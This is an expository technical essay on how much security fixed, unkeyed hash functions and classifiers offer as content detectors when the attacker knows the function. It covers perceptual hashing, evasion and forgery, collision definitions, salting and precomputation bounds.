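# Security of fixed, unkeyed classifiers and hash fingerprints when the attacker knows the function

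## Hash functions, detectors and what an attacker may know

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, and always returns the same value for the same file. Online platforms use these values as fingerprints, comparing each upload's value with a list of values from known illegal or harmful images. Other detectors use a learned model instead of a list to score each item, for instance to flag AI-generated text or material that would help someone build a weapon. In both cases the detector may be one fixed function that outsiders can obtain, because the operator published it or because it is part of software that runs on their own devices. Someone with a copy can test inputs on their own computer for as long as they like. The question is what security the detector still offers against that person.

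### Two kinds of detector

Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* describes the list-based detector in two stages. Offline, the operator hashes each image, recording or video that someone has already judged to be offending, and stores the result. Later, when a user uploads a file, the platform hashes it with the same function and looks for that hash among the stored values. If there is a match, the platform may block the file, send it to a reviewer or report it, depending on its policy. If H is the hash function and L is the list of stored hashes, the detector flags a file x when H(x) is in L.

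The list holds hash values, not images, so organisations can share it without sharing the material itself. This only works if nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash, which Farid counts among the properties a good hash needs. According to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, several shared databases exist for child sexual abuse material, one for terrorist content and one for intimate images shared without consent. Such a list can only catch material that somebody has already found. Hash matching also compares whole images, not the things in them, so two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

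A classifier can flag content that nobody has seen before. Engineers train a model on labelled examples, the model gives each new item a score s(x), and the detector flags the item when s(x) reaches a threshold t. Lowering t catches more bad material but also flags more innocent material. The detector has no stored value to compare with, so it is hard to define a "collision" for a classifier. With only a yes-or-no output, any three inputs include two that get the same answer.

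### Exact and perceptual hashes

Cryptographers design exact hash functions so that any edit scrambles the result. Farid gives an example with MD5, an older function that returns 128 bits. The MD5 value of the text "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" begins 7b2cc72c. If the first letter is made lowercase, the value begins 6df033f2, and the rest changes just as thoroughly. When two values differ, they give no indication of how similar the files are. Two different files are extremely unlikely to match by accident, but removing a video's metadata or altering one pixel of an image is enough to stop the file from matching the original.

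A perceptual hash tolerates edits of this sort. Ofcom describes a simple one that converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 or 0 for each square depending on how its brightness compares with the average. Recompressing or resizing the picture leaves most of the resulting 25 bits unchanged. The detector now needs a measure of distance d between two hash values and a tolerance ε. It flags x when some value h in the list satisfies d(H(x), h) ≤ ε.

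Farid starts with an even cruder example, the average red, green and blue of the whole image. A photograph of a welder has the value (92, 88, 73). A slightly altered copy might have (91, 88, 73), at a distance of 1, while a photograph of a sunflower has (155, 153, 17), at a distance of about 106. Any tolerance between 1 and 106 sorts these three pictures correctly, but no tolerance correctly sorts millions of pictures. A larger tolerance catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images, and Ofcom knows of no perceptual hash that avoids both kinds of error.

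The tolerance also gives an attacker more hash values that produce a match. If the operator of the 25-bit hash accepts up to two differing bits, each entry in the list matches 326 of the 33,554,432 possible values instead of one.

### Evasion and forgery

An *evasion* attack makes a detector miss something it should flag, and a *forgery* attack makes it flag something it should not. Ofcom mentions both as attacks on perceptual hashing, calling them deliberate false negatives and false positives. The terms are less settled in machine learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "evasion" for any attack that changes an input so that a model misclassifies it, including as a class the attacker chooses. That definition also covers forgery as defined here.

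Evasion and forgery are worth distinguishing because they harm different people. Evasion harms those whom the detector protects, such as the person in an abusive image that keeps circulating. Forgery harms whoever sends or owns the innocent item. They may lose an account or be reported to the police over a picture in which nobody can see anything wrong. If the detector looks for AI-generated text, the victim of a forgery is a human author accused of not writing their own work. Forgery also harms the operator, since enough forged matches will overwhelm the reviewers.

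The two attacks can also differ greatly in difficulty on the same system. Changing one pixel of an image is enough to evade a list of exact hashes. Forgery requires finding a different file with the same hash as a listed one, and the classical security properties of hash functions describe how hard that is.

### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

There are three such properties, and each of them rules out a particular attack on a content list.

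- *Preimage resistance*: given a hash value, no feasible attacker can find an input that produces it. Without it, someone with a leaked list of values could make a junk file that matches an entry and send it to a victim.
- *Second-preimage resistance*: given one input, no feasible attacker can find a different input with the same hash value. Without it, someone who has a listed picture could make a harmless one that matches it.
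- *Collision resistance*: no feasible attacker can find any two different inputs with the same hash value, even when choosing both freely. Without it, someone could prepare a harmless picture and an offending one with the same value, spread the first, and then report the second so that its value enters the list.

Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, point out that the usual informal definitions don't specify who picks the "given" input, or whether the function is fixed or drawn at random from a larger set. They give seven formal definitions where textbooks have three names. In the standard version of second-preimage resistance, the function and the first input are both chosen at random and given to the attacker, whose success is measured as the probability of finding a different input with the same hash value. In the definition of collision resistance, only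 the function is chosen at random.

Collision resistance is the most demanding of the three properties because the attacker has the most freedom. Anyone who can find second preimages can find collisions, since any input and its second preimage form a collision. But being able to find a collision does not always make second preimages easy to find. Rogaway and Shrimpton take a good hash function and redefine it so that the all-zeros message and the all-ones message get the same value. Anyone can then write down a collision, but a randomly chosen message is almost never one of those two, so finding a second preimage for it is as hard as before.

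How strongly collision resistance implies preimage resistance depends on how much the function compresses. An attacker who can invert the function can look for a collision by hashing a random m-bit input and inverting the n-bit result. If many inputs share that value, the preimage found will probably differ from the original input, and the two form a collision. The argument can fail when the value has no other preimage, and Rogaway and Shrimpton bound the loss by 2^(n−m). This is a negligible 2^−128 for a function from 256 bits to 128 bits, but for a function that does not compress the bound is 1, so the argument proves nothing.

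### Why collisions exist, and what it costs to find one

Every hash function that compresses has collisions. Bellare and Rogaway show this with a pigeonhole argument about SHA-1, which produces 160-bit values. There are 2^256 messages of exactly 256 bits but only 2^160 possible values, so there are 2^96 messages per value on average. Collision resistance can therefore only mean that collisions are hard to find.

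An attacker can always search for a collision by hashing random inputs and comparing the results, which limits how hard collisions can be to find. Among q inputs there are q(q−1)/2 pairs, and if the n-bit hash values look random, each pair matches with probability 1/2^n. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of q, a collision becomes likely once q is near 2^(n/2), which is far smaller than the 2^n possible values. This is called the birthday bound. O'Neill's *Foundations of Applied Cryptography* gives the success probability as at least 0.3 · q(q−1)/2^n, which is about 30% at q = 2^(n/2).

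Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^48 evaluations, or 280 trillion, for a 96-bit value. A machine that computes a billion hashes per second would finish in a little over three days. For a 256-bit value it takes about 2^128 evaluations, and the same machine would need about 10^22 years. Finding a preimage or second preimage by brute force takes far more evaluations, about 2^96 for a 96-bit value, because the attacker has to match one particular value. If matching any entry in a list of a million is enough, the number falls to about 2^76.

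The birthday bound gives an amount of work that is enough to find a collision, but a badly designed function may require much less. O'Neill's example is a function that returns the remainder of x after division by a number K. The inputs 0 and K collide, so the attacker doesn't need to search. Real functions have had less obvious flaws. By the bound, finding a collision should take 2^64 evaluations for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1. By 2006 cryptanalysts were finding MD5 collisions in a minute, and in 2017 a team found one for SHA-1 with about 2^63 work. The large browser makers stopped accepting certificates that relied on SHA-1 in the same year. For SHA-256, which returns 256 bits, O'Neill lists no attack better than the birthday search, but nobody has proved that a better one is impossible.

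### Two meanings of "key"

The formal definition of collision resistance contains a key, and readers who know keys from encryption will probably misread it. The definition is about a family of functions H_K, one for each value of K. When someone sets up the system, they draw K at random and publish it. The attacker receives K and then has to produce two inputs that collide under H_K. O'Neill adds an exclamation mark to the remark that this key is not secret. It is an index that says which member of the family is in use. (It also has nothing to do with the public key of an encryption scheme, which has a private counterpart. The index of a hash family has none.)

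Drawing K at random helps even if the attacker sees it, because the attacker's program has to exist before the draw, so nobody can have written a collision for that K into it. A fixed compressing function lacks this protection, because there is always a short program that prints a collision for it. A random K does not fix a bad design, however. In the remainder example K is random and public, and the attack works for every K.

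A *secret key* is a random value that the detector uses and the attacker does not have. The operator can use it to compute something that outsiders cannot, which is how some watermarks for AI-generated text work. The key must stay secret on every machine where the detector runs.

The hash functions in practical use have neither kind of key. O'Neill describes MD5, SHA-2 and SHA-3 as "keyless", meaning that each is formally a family with a single member, whose key is the empty string. Rogaway and Shrimpton see a problem in this, because a designer may prove a protocol secure for a randomly drawn function and then use SHA-1, which can't naturally be regarded as the result of a random draw. Most deployed classifiers are in the same position. Their training involved randomness, but all users share the same finished model, and an attacker may have studied it for months.

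### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the detector can be divided into three levels. At the lowest, the attacker has no access to the detector and has to work blind, by cropping and recompressing images or by preparing an input against some other model and hoping it also works on the detector. At the next level, *black-box* access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. NIST also classes the blind attacker as black-box. The output may be a label or a confidence score, and a score is more useful because it shows whether a small change went in the right direction. At the highest level, *white-box* access, the attacker has the full description of the function. NIST's definition also includes the training data, but an attacker who has the finished function can compute every output without it. The operator of an online service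 can count queries and cut off a suspicious customer, but has no such control over someone running their own copy.

An attacker may also have partial knowledge, which NIST calls gray-box. For content lists, the most important gray-box case is a public hash function with a hidden list. Hiding the list does little to prevent evasion, because the attacker can hash the original and edited files and check that the two values are far enough apart. It hinders forgery more, because the attacker needs a listed value, or at least a file that is probably on the list.

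Under a principle cryptographers have had since 1883, the operator may hide the function but should not rely on its secrecy for security. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published it that year as the second of six principles for military ciphers. As Petitcolas (2023) translates it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a cipher system should not depend on being secret, so that an enemy can steal it "without causing trouble". Security must therefore lie in the choice of the key alone. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* cites the security researcher Steve Bellovin, who reads Kerckhoffs as recommending neither full publication nor full secrecy, only that the system should remain secure if the enemy gets a copy.

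Secrecy gives only weak protection. It delays attackers, and an attacker limited to queries has a harder job than one with the weights, but NIST reports that neural networks remain vulnerable to attackers who see only labels or scores. Petitcolas also draws a more general lesson from Kerckhoffs, that any secret is a place where the system can break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A trained model is much harder to replace than a key of 128 random bits, and so is a hash function once several organisations have filled their databases with its values.

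Kerckhoffs's advice assumes that the system has a secret key. An unkeyed detector has none, so an attacker who knows the design knows the whole function, and any remaining security must come from the difficulty of some computation on it. For a hash function, the obvious candidate is finding a collision, but the standard definition of that difficulty applies to a function drawn at random from a family, and SHA-256 was not chosen that way.

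## Why a fixed hash function always has an efficient collision finder

Every compressing hash function has collisions. For SHA-256, two strings of at most 256 bits must collide, because there are 2^257 − 1 such strings and only 2^256 hash values. A program that only prints those two strings is a collision finder. It contains at most 64 bytes of data besides the print commands, and it finishes at once. This program exists even though nobody knows which strings to put in it.

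The argument works for every fixed function with an n-bit output, because some two strings of at most n bits must collide. An efficient program that outputs a collision therefore exists for SHA-256, so when cryptographers call SHA-256 collision resistant, they mean that nobody knows such a program. It is hard to see how a mathematical definition could express what people know. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006) calls this problem the foundations-of-hashing dilemma. Bellare and Rogaway make the same point about SHA-1 with a program of two print statements, and the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes it about SHA-512.

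The usual definitions limit the running time and length of an attacker's program, but not the work that went into writing it. The best way known to write a program that outputs a SHA-256 collision is to search for a collision first, and that search doesn't count toward the finished program's running time.

### The keyed and unkeyed definitions

Rogaway writes both definitions as the probability that an attacker C succeeds, known as C's *advantage*. For a family of functions H_K it is

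Adv_keyed(C) = Pr[ K drawn at random; (X, X′) ← C(K) : X ≠ X′ and H_K(X) = H_K(X′) ].

The part before the colon describes the experiment, and the part after it is the condition for success. C receives the random key K and outputs two strings. For a single function H there is no key, and C receives nothing:

Adv_unkeyed(C) = Pr[ (X, X′) ← C : X ≠ X′ and H(X) = H(X′) ].

The only randomness in the second formula comes from C. Whether a particular pair collides is a fixed fact about H, so a program that always prints a colliding pair has advantage 1. Such a program exists for every compressing function, including MD5 and SHA-256. If "secure" means that every efficient attacker has a small advantage, then no fixed compressing function is secure, and the definition doesn't distinguish good functions from bad ones.

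In the first formula, a pair stored in the program helps only if it collides under the key that is drawn. Bellare and Rogaway isolate this effect with a game in which the attacker must name both strings before seeing K. Running time doesn't matter, because the best pair can be part of the program. The highest possible advantage is the largest share of keys under which any one pair collides. This share is 1 for a single fixed function, but for a well-designed family with 2^128 keys it is tiny for messages of any practical length.

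An attacker can store more than one pair, but this doesn't help much. If each pair works for one key, a table of 2^50 collisions covers one key in 2^78. To be sure of winning, the attacker would need a collision for every key, which is more than an efficient program can store.

### SHA-1 has no random key

To apply the keyed definition to a real function, one has to say what its key is and who chose it at random. SHA-1 starts every computation from the same 160-bit initial value, so one could call that value the key and suppose that NIST chose it at random from the 2^160 possibilities. Rogaway finds this unconvincing. NIST never said that it chose anything at random, and the value, 67452301 EFCDAB89 98BADCFE 10325476 C3D2E1F0, doesn't look random. If the bytes in each group are reversed, the first two groups count up from 01 23 45 67 to 89 AB CD EF, and the next two count back down. Rogaway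 also expects that a method for finding collisions with this initial value would work with other values too, in which case the choice of value adds little security.

Bellare and Rogaway treat a different part of SHA-1 as the key: the four 32-bit constants that the function adds in during its 80 steps. These aren't random either, since they are the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10, each multiplied by 2^30 and rounded down. A designer may have good reason to use such numbers, because outsiders can see that nobody chose them to hide a weakness.

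One could also imagine that NIST picked SHA-1 as a whole from a larger collection of functions, but nobody has said what the other members would be.

The keyed theory also differs from practice in how signers hash messages. In the keyed version of a signature scheme, the signer draws K, publishes it with the verification key, and hashes every message under K. A signer who uses plain SHA-256 does none of this, so a theorem about the keyed scheme is about a different system from the one in use. Bellare and Rogaway concede that the keyed definition moves theory away from functions like SHA-1 but write that no alternative is known, although Rogaway's own paper offers two.

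### Uniform attackers

One alternative is to restrict the attacker. Theorists often replace the single function with an infinite sequence, with one function H_n for each output length n, and ask how the attacker's chances change as n grows. A *uniform* attacker is a single program that receives n and has to find a collision in H_n. The program is finite, so it can't contain a collision for each of infinitely many lengths. Rogaway calls an unkeyed sequence collision resistant if every uniform attacker that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every c.

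A *non-uniform* attacker can also use any advice string of bounded length for each n, even one that nobody knows how to compute. Two colliding strings take only about 2n bits, so the advice for each n can contain a collision in H_n for the attacker to output, and the dilemma applies again.

Freitag, Ghoshal and Komargodski, in *Optimal Security for Keyed Hash Functions*, agree that finding collisions in a fixed function is interesting only for uniform attackers, but they give several reasons why theorists prefer security against non-uniform ones. Real attackers design programs for one specific function and may prepare for a long time. The advice given to a non-uniform attacker also covers attacks that nobody has discovered yet, and proofs about larger systems need components that withstand non-uniform attackers. The drawback is that the model includes some attackers who could never exist.

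The uniform definition is also weak because it only concerns what happens as the output length n grows without limit. A uniform program could contain collisions for every output length up to 10,000 and still count as a failed collision finder. So even if SHA-256 belonged to a sequence that was secure in this sense, we could conclude nothing about the security of SHA-256 itself.

### Theorems about attacks that people know

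Rogaway's main proposal keeps the single function and changes how theorists state their theorems. To prove that a system is secure, cryptographers usually give a *reduction*, a procedure that turns any attack on the system into an attack on something it relies on, here the hash function. Rogaway distinguishes three ways of stating the result:

- *Existential*: if there is an effective algorithm A that attacks the system, there is an effective algorithm C that finds collisions in H.
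- *Code-constructive*: if you know an effective algorithm A that attacks the system, you know an effective algorithm C that finds collisions in H.
- *Black-box constructive*: if you possess effective means of attacking the system, you possess effective means of finding collisions in H.

The existential form is the traditional one, but it is trivially true for a fixed function. An effective collision finder C always exists, so the statement holds for every system, including those that are easy to break.

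For the code-constructive form, the proof must contain a written procedure that turns the code of A into the code of a working C, so the mere existence of a program that prints a collision is not enough. The black-box form requires more, because C may run A but not look inside it. The reduction must therefore work even if A is a sealed device or a person who can forge signatures but can't explain how. It also works when the code of A is known, since anyone who has the code can run it.

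Rogaway calls this the human-ignorance or explicit-reduction approach and traces parts of it to earlier work. The cryptographer Doug Stinson had already studied reductions between problems on a fixed hash function, partly because a reduction doesn't require a definition of "infeasible".

### Worked example: hash, then sign

In a digital signature scheme, the signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check signatures. If the scheme can sign only n-bit strings, the signer signs a longer message X by computing its hash H(X) and signing that instead. Rogaway uses this construction to show how an explicit reduction works.

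The forger A receives the verification key and may ask for signatures on messages X_1, X_2 and so on. A wins by producing a valid signature on a message X* that the signer has not signed. Let p be the probability that A wins. When A wins, there are two possibilities for the hash of X*.

The hash of X* may equal the hash of an earlier message X_i. The signer signed X_i but not X*, so the two messages are different and form a collision. The program C finds this collision by generating its own signing and verification keys, running A, using the signing key to answer A's requests, and comparing the hash values at the end.

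Otherwise, H(X*) differs from all the earlier hash values, so the inner signer has never signed it, and A's signature is a forgery against the inner scheme. A second program B obtains this forgery by running A and passing the hash of each requested message to the real inner signer.

Every win for A is of one kind or the other, so the advantages add up:

Adv_inner(B) + Adv_unkeyed(C) ≥ p.

If A forges signatures half the time, then B or C succeeds at least a quarter of the time. Both programs run A once and otherwise do little more than compute hashes and signatures for A's requests, so they are nearly as fast as A. Anyone who can forge signatures in the combined scheme can therefore forge them in the inner scheme or produce a collision in H. The inequality is informative because C is the specific program written out in the proof. If C could be any program, the inequality would be worthless,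 since some program has advantage 1 anyway.

Rogaway treats the inner structure of common hash functions in the same way. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2 use the Merkle–Damgård construction, which cuts a message into blocks and adds a block that encodes its length. A small function h combines the first block with a starting value, then combines the result with the second block, and so on. Given two different messages with the same final value, one can always find a collision in h by working backwards. If the messages have different lengths, their length blocks differ, so the last inputs to h differ although the outputs agree. If the lengths are equal, one steps back through both computations until the inputs to h differ, and at that step the outputs still agree.

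The reduction is even shorter for an attacker who has two pictures with the same hash and plants one of them on a content list of exact hashes, because the two pictures are themselves a collision.

### What an explicit reduction leaves open

These theorems justify trusting a system if its hash function can be trusted, but they give no reason to trust the hash function. The hash-then-sign theorem holds for both MD5 and SHA-256, but it offers no protection with MD5, because anyone can produce MD5 collisions without first breaking a signature scheme. Rogaway acknowledges that the paper gives no guidance on building or recognising a function whose collisions people will fail to find. The evidence for SHA-256 is still that cryptanalysts have searched for collisions for years without success.

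Rogaway argues that the transfer is still useful in practice, whatever the mathematical truth turns out to be. If people take 100 years to learn how to factor huge numbers, a signature scheme with an explicit reduction from factoring is safe from forgery for those 100 years, even if a fast factoring algorithm existed all along without anyone knowing it.

Rogaway expects some readers to find the approach "fishy" because it never defines when an unkeyed function is collision resistant. He replies that theorems about concrete functions don't define an absolute notion of security for keyed functions either, but only relate one advantage to another. This reply is only partly convincing, because for a keyed family a cryptographer can at least conjecture that no attacker within a given budget has an advantage above 2^−40, and others can try to refute it. The corresponding conjecture for an unkeyed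 function is false. A cryptographer can claim only that nobody currently knows a collision, which someone could refute by publishing one but nobody can prove.

The same approach works for any public function, provided it is clear which output would count as a break. Rogaway suggests using it for a fixed block cipher E, an encryption function for short blocks, with the assumption that nobody can find a key K and an input X for which E_K(X) = X. A break is easy to define for an exact hash, because anyone can quickly check whether two files collide, but harder to define for a detector meant to flag everything harmful, because people may disagree about whether an item is harmful.

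### Attackers who precompute

So far the advice has been a string that nobody knows, but an attacker can also compute useful advice and store it. Hhan, Jo and Liu (2026), in *An Operator-Norm Approach to Security with Quantum Advice*, point out that designers standardise only a few hash functions and that many applications rely on them for years. An attacker can therefore do a lot of work on one of these functions once and reuse the results in many later attacks.

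Theorists model precomputation with a two-stage attacker. In the first stage, the attacker has unlimited access to the function and prepares S bits of advice for the second. In the second, it receives a task and may evaluate the function at most T times. To make proofs possible, theorists treat the hash function as random, so the bounds cover attacks that work on any function but not attacks that exploit a flaw in a particular design.

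In 1980, Martin Hellman described a trade-off between S and T for finding preimages. The attacker computes long chains, in which each hash value determines the next input, and stores only each chain's start and end. Given a new hash value, the attacker continues the chain until it reaches a stored end, then recomputes that chain from its start to find the preimage. *T/Key* (2017) gives Hellman's trade-off for a random function with 2^n possible values as T · S² ≥ 2^(2n), with S counted in table entries. For a 96-bit value, about 2^64 entries and 2^64 evaluations are enough, instead of 2^96 evaluations. Building the table still takes about 2^96 evaluations, but the attacker does that only once. A later refinement, the rainbow table, improves this by no more than a constant factor.

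For collisions in a fixed function there is no trade-off. The attacker stores one pair, and T can be zero.

### Salting

The standard countermeasure is a *salt*, a random value that the function takes as an additional input. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson described salting passwords in 1979. If the salt is public and the attacker learns it only after preparing the advice, it is the same thing as the public key of a hash family.

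If the salt has κ bits, an attacker can store collisions for S different salts, and the salt used will be one of them with probability S/2^κ. If it isn't, the attacker can still run a birthday search with T evaluations, which succeeds with probability about T²/2^n. Dong, Liu and Wu (2024) proved in *Tight Characterizations for Preprocessing against Cryptographic Salting* that no attack does substantially better, since the success probability is at most about 2T²/2^n + 2S/2^κ. Researchers already knew this for collisions in a single salted random function. The new theorem covers any attack game and a range of idealised models, and it removes a factor of T from the second term of an earlier general bound.

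The proof uses the fact that the attacker prepares the advice before learning the salt. Suppose that an attacker with S bits of advice succeeds with probability ε, and test the same attacker on L random salts. The chance of winning all L tests is at least ε^L. Now replace the advice with S random bits. These equal the real advice with probability 2^−S, so the chance of winning all L tests falls by a factor of 2^S at most. An attacker without real advice wins each test with probability at most γ, apart from a small allowance for salts that come up twice, so the chance of winning all of them is at most (γ + L/2^κ)^L. Combining these gives

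ε ≤ 2^(S/L) · (γ + L/2^κ),

and setting L = S gives 2γ + 2S/2^κ. For collisions, γ is about T²/2^n.

Suppose an attacker has 2^60 bits of advice about a 256-bit hash with a 128-bit salt, and makes 2^64 evaluations after learning the salt. The birthday term is about 2^−127 and the advice term is about 2^−67, so the attacker has almost no chance of finding a collision. Without a salt, the salt length κ is zero and the bound is above 1. It can't be lower, because a short program can store a collision for a fixed function and output it.

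Quantum computers change the birthday term but not the advice term. Dong and colleagues bound a quantum attacker's success probability by roughly T³/2^n + S/2^κ, so for a 256-bit hash a collision becomes likely at around 2^85 evaluations instead of 2^128. But the known quantum attack needs an enormous amount of memory. According to *Compressed Oracle Duality* (2026), most researchers therefore consider a move to 384-bit outputs overly cautious, though nobody has proved that such a speed-up requires so much memory.

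Hhan and colleagues have tightened the bounds on finding preimages for quantum attackers whose stored advice may be a quantum state. If inputs and outputs both have n bits, the new bound reduces the term that depends on the advice from ST/2^κ to ST/2^(κ+n).

### Salts in iterated hash functions

The bound above is for a function that processes the salt and the whole message in one step. In the keyed version of Merkle–Damgård that researchers usually study, the salt replaces the starting value, so it enters only with the first block. Each intermediate value is then combined with the next block in the same way that the salt was combined with the first.

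An attacker can exploit this by storing collisions for S possible intermediate values. Given the real salt, the attacker tries T different first blocks, looking for one that leads to a stored value. The collision stored for that value then completes a collision for the real salt. With S targets and T attempts, this succeeds with probability about ST/2^n. Longer messages give the attacker more chances to reach a stored value. *Time-Space Lower Bounds for Finding Collisions in Merkle-Damgård Hash Functions* (Akshima, Guo and Liu, 2022) gives the best known success probability for messages of B blocks as about (STB + T²)/2^n. Without a limit on length it is ST²/2^n, which is S times the birthday term.

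Freitag and colleagues calculate this for a function with SHA-1's dimensions. They assume an attacker with about 1,000 terabytes of stored advice and a machine that computes 3 billion hashes per second over a long weekend, so S is 2^53 and T is 2^50. The attack finds a collision for a random salt with a probability of about 2^−7. If the salt protected as well as it does in a one-step function, the probability would be about 2^−60. With a 256-bit output, the same attack succeeds with a probability of about 2^−103, so the salt's weaker protection does not threaten SHA-256 in practice at this scale.

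A designer can avoid the loss by feeding the salt into h with every block. Freitag and colleagues prove that this restores the bound for a one-step function, up to constant factors. Each call to h then has less room for the message, so hashing takes up to twice as many calls if h accepts three times as many bits as it returns, but the output can be shorter. To keep an attacker with S = T = 2^60 below a success probability of 2^−50, ordinary Merkle–Damgård needs at least 230 output bits, while the version with the salt in every block needs 170.

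For the ordinary construction, the known attack on messages of B blocks has not been proved the best possible in every case. *On Time-Space Tradeoffs for Bounded-Length Collisions in Merkle-Damgård Hashing* (Ghoshal and Komargodski, 2022) proves that it is, up to minor factors, for every constant B. Akshima and colleagues proved it for all B when ST² is at most 2^n. When ST² is larger, their bound does not rule out an attack up to S times better.

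The operator of a content list could draw a random salt when setting up the list and publish it with the hash function. Collisions that attackers had stored before the draw would then almost certainly be useless. Any work they do afterwards counts towards T, so the output must be long enough to keep T²/2^n small over the whole life of the list. Organisations that share a list would have to agree on one salt, and adding a salt to an existing list would require rehashing the original files.

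## Security definitions that work without a key

If the operator of an existing list cannot add a salt, the list's security depends on the fixed function alone. How much security the function provides depends on who supplies the two files that must not match.

### Which property each use needs

Suppose a company's devices run only reviewed programs. A reviewer inspects each program and adds its SHA-256 value to a list, and the devices run any program whose value is on the list. A dishonest developer could write a harmless program and a harmful one with the same value, submit the harmless one, and distribute the harmful one after approval. The developer chooses both programs, so the company needs collision resistance.

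If the developer is honest, an outsider who wants the devices to run a harmful program has to find one with the same hash as a program the developer wrote. Second-preimage resistance is enough to prevent this.

It is harder to say which of the two a list of illegal pictures needs. Someone who wants to frame an innocent user starts from a picture already on the list, which looks like a second-preimage problem. But the offender who made that picture could have created it together with an innocent-looking picture that matches it, before the police ever saw it. The operator can rely on second-preimage resistance only for pictures whose maker had no interest in a false match.

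Preimage resistance matters when the list leaks and someone tries to recover the content behind the values. It gives only limited privacy, because anyone who already has a copy of a picture can hash it and check whether the value is on the list, whatever the function. A function can also be preimage resistant and still reveal part of its input. For example, a hash value could consist of the first 100 bits of a file and the SHA-256 value of the rest. Finding a complete input would be as hard as for SHA-256, but every value would reveal those 100 bits. Conversely, an attacker who breaks preimage resistance may find only a file of random noise with the right value, not the original picture.

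### The seven definitions

Each of Rogaway and Shrimpton's seven definitions specifies how the function and the challenge (the item the attacker has to match) are chosen. Either choice can be random or worst-case. A worst-case definition measures the attacker's success on the function or challenge that suits the attacker best. The last column of the table shows whether a single fixed function that compresses its input can meet the definition.

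| Name | The attacker has to find | Function | Challenge | Possible for one fixed function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre | an input with a given hash value | random | hash value of a random input | yes |
| ePre ("everywhere") | an input with a given hash value | random | worst-case hash value | no |
| aPre ("always") | an input with a given hash value | worst-case | hash value of a random input | yes |
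| Sec | a second input with the same value as a given one | random | random input | yes |
| eSec ("everywhere") | a second input with the same value as a given one | random | worst-case input | no |
| aSec ("always") | a second input with the same value as a given one | worst-case | random input | yes |
| Coll | any two inputs with the same value | random | none | no |

When there is only one function, drawing it at random is the same as taking the worst case, so Pre becomes the same as aPre, and Sec the same as aSec. In ePre, eSec and Coll, the function was the only random element, so once it is fixed, the attacker's program can contain the answer. Rogaway and Shrimpton leave out the combination of a worst-case function and a worst-case challenge for the same reason.

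They also describe the worst-case definitions as two-stage games. In the eSec game, the attacker first chooses an input, then receives a randomly drawn function and must find a second input that collides with the first. This fits an approval list whose operator draws a new salt after each submission, because a dishonest developer must submit the harmless program before learning which function will apply to it. Drawing the salt afterward also lets the operator rely on a weaker property of the hash family, because collision resistance implies eSec but not the reverse.

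A separate salt for each entry is practical when a device checks a program against one specified entry. It is impractical for a list of illegal pictures, because an upload might match any entry. With a million entries, the platform would have to hash each upload a million times.

### Why a random challenge helps

In the aSec game the attacker may choose the function, but then receives a random input. The definition therefore covers even a designer who picked the weakest member of a family on purpose. For a single function H, the attacker's advantage is

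Adv(A) = Pr[ M drawn at random from all m-bit strings; M′ ← A(M) : M ≠ M′ and H(M) = H(M′) ].

An attacker's program can store answers here too, but each answer works only for challenges with the same hash value. If H spreads its inputs evenly over 2^256 values, a program that stores 2^50 files with different values can answer one challenge in 2^206. Hellman's chains use storage more efficiently than a plain table, but their trade-off for an n-bit value is T · S² ≥ 2^(2n), where S is storage and T is later work. With S and T equal, an attacker needs about 2^171 of each for a 256-bit value.

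A numerical conjecture about the difficulty of finding second preimages in SHA-256 itself can therefore be true, unlike one about finding collisions in it.

Rogaway and Shrimpton recommend aPre and aSec for protocols whose users will use a function like SHA-1. If the designer's proof assumes only that the function is aSec-secure, it doesn't have to treat SHA-1 as a randomly chosen function. Such a proof is hard to find when the attacker can influence the first input, as in the hash-then-sign scheme, where the forger chooses the messages that the signer signs.

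### When the challenge is not random

The definition draws the challenge uniformly from all strings of a certain length, but real files are not random strings. Every standard PNG picture begins with the same 16 bytes, which are an 8-byte signature followed by the length and name of the first data block. A random string begins with those bytes with probability 2^−128. If SHA-256 were changed to give all files with this beginning the same value, the new function would still be as good as SHA-256 under aSec, up to 2^−128, but any two PNG pictures would match. So to rely on aSec security for pictures, one also has to assume that finding a match for a picture is at least as hard as finding one for a random string. This is plausible for SHA-256, whose design takes no account of file formats.

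Once the list is fixed and published, nothing is random. For a given list of a million SHA-256 values, there is almost certainly a short program that prints a false match, meaning a file that is not one of the originals but whose hash is on the list. This is because each value has about 2^256 preimages among the 512-bit strings alone. The statement "no efficient program produces a false match for this list" is therefore false, just as it is false that no efficient program prints a SHA-256 collision.

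The definition is still useful for entries that nobody could predict. Suppose people start looking for a second preimage of an item added to the list today. One can treat their whole effort, both thinking and computing, as a single algorithm that takes the item as input and anything they prepared earlier as advice. If the item was random, an aSec bound limits the chance that this algorithm succeeds within a given amount of work. The argument doesn't apply to a collision search, which has no input that could be random, so there the operator has to rely on explicit reductions and on what people know.

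### Limiting the number of collisions

Another approach accepts that an attacker may have stored some collisions and limits how far the attacker can get beyond them. Bitansky and Lin, in *One-Message Zero Knowledge and Non-Malleable Commitments*, credit this idea to Nir Bitansky, Yael Kalai and Omer Paneth, who presented it in 2018 under the name *multi-collision resistance* for keyless hash functions. A K-way collision is a set of K different inputs that all have the same hash value. Roughly, a function H has the property if every efficient attacker A with an S-bit advice string z has only a negligible chance of producing a K-way collision once K is noticeably larger than the number of inputs that S bits could hold:

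Pr[ (X_1, …, X_K) ← A(z) : the inputs all differ and H(X_1) = … = H(X_K) ] is negligible for every z.

Suppose the attacker has a million bits of advice, about 125 kilobytes, and H maps 512-bit inputs to 256-bit values. The simplest attack is to store colliding inputs in full. At 512 bits each, about 1,950 inputs fit, so the program can print a 1,950-way collision.

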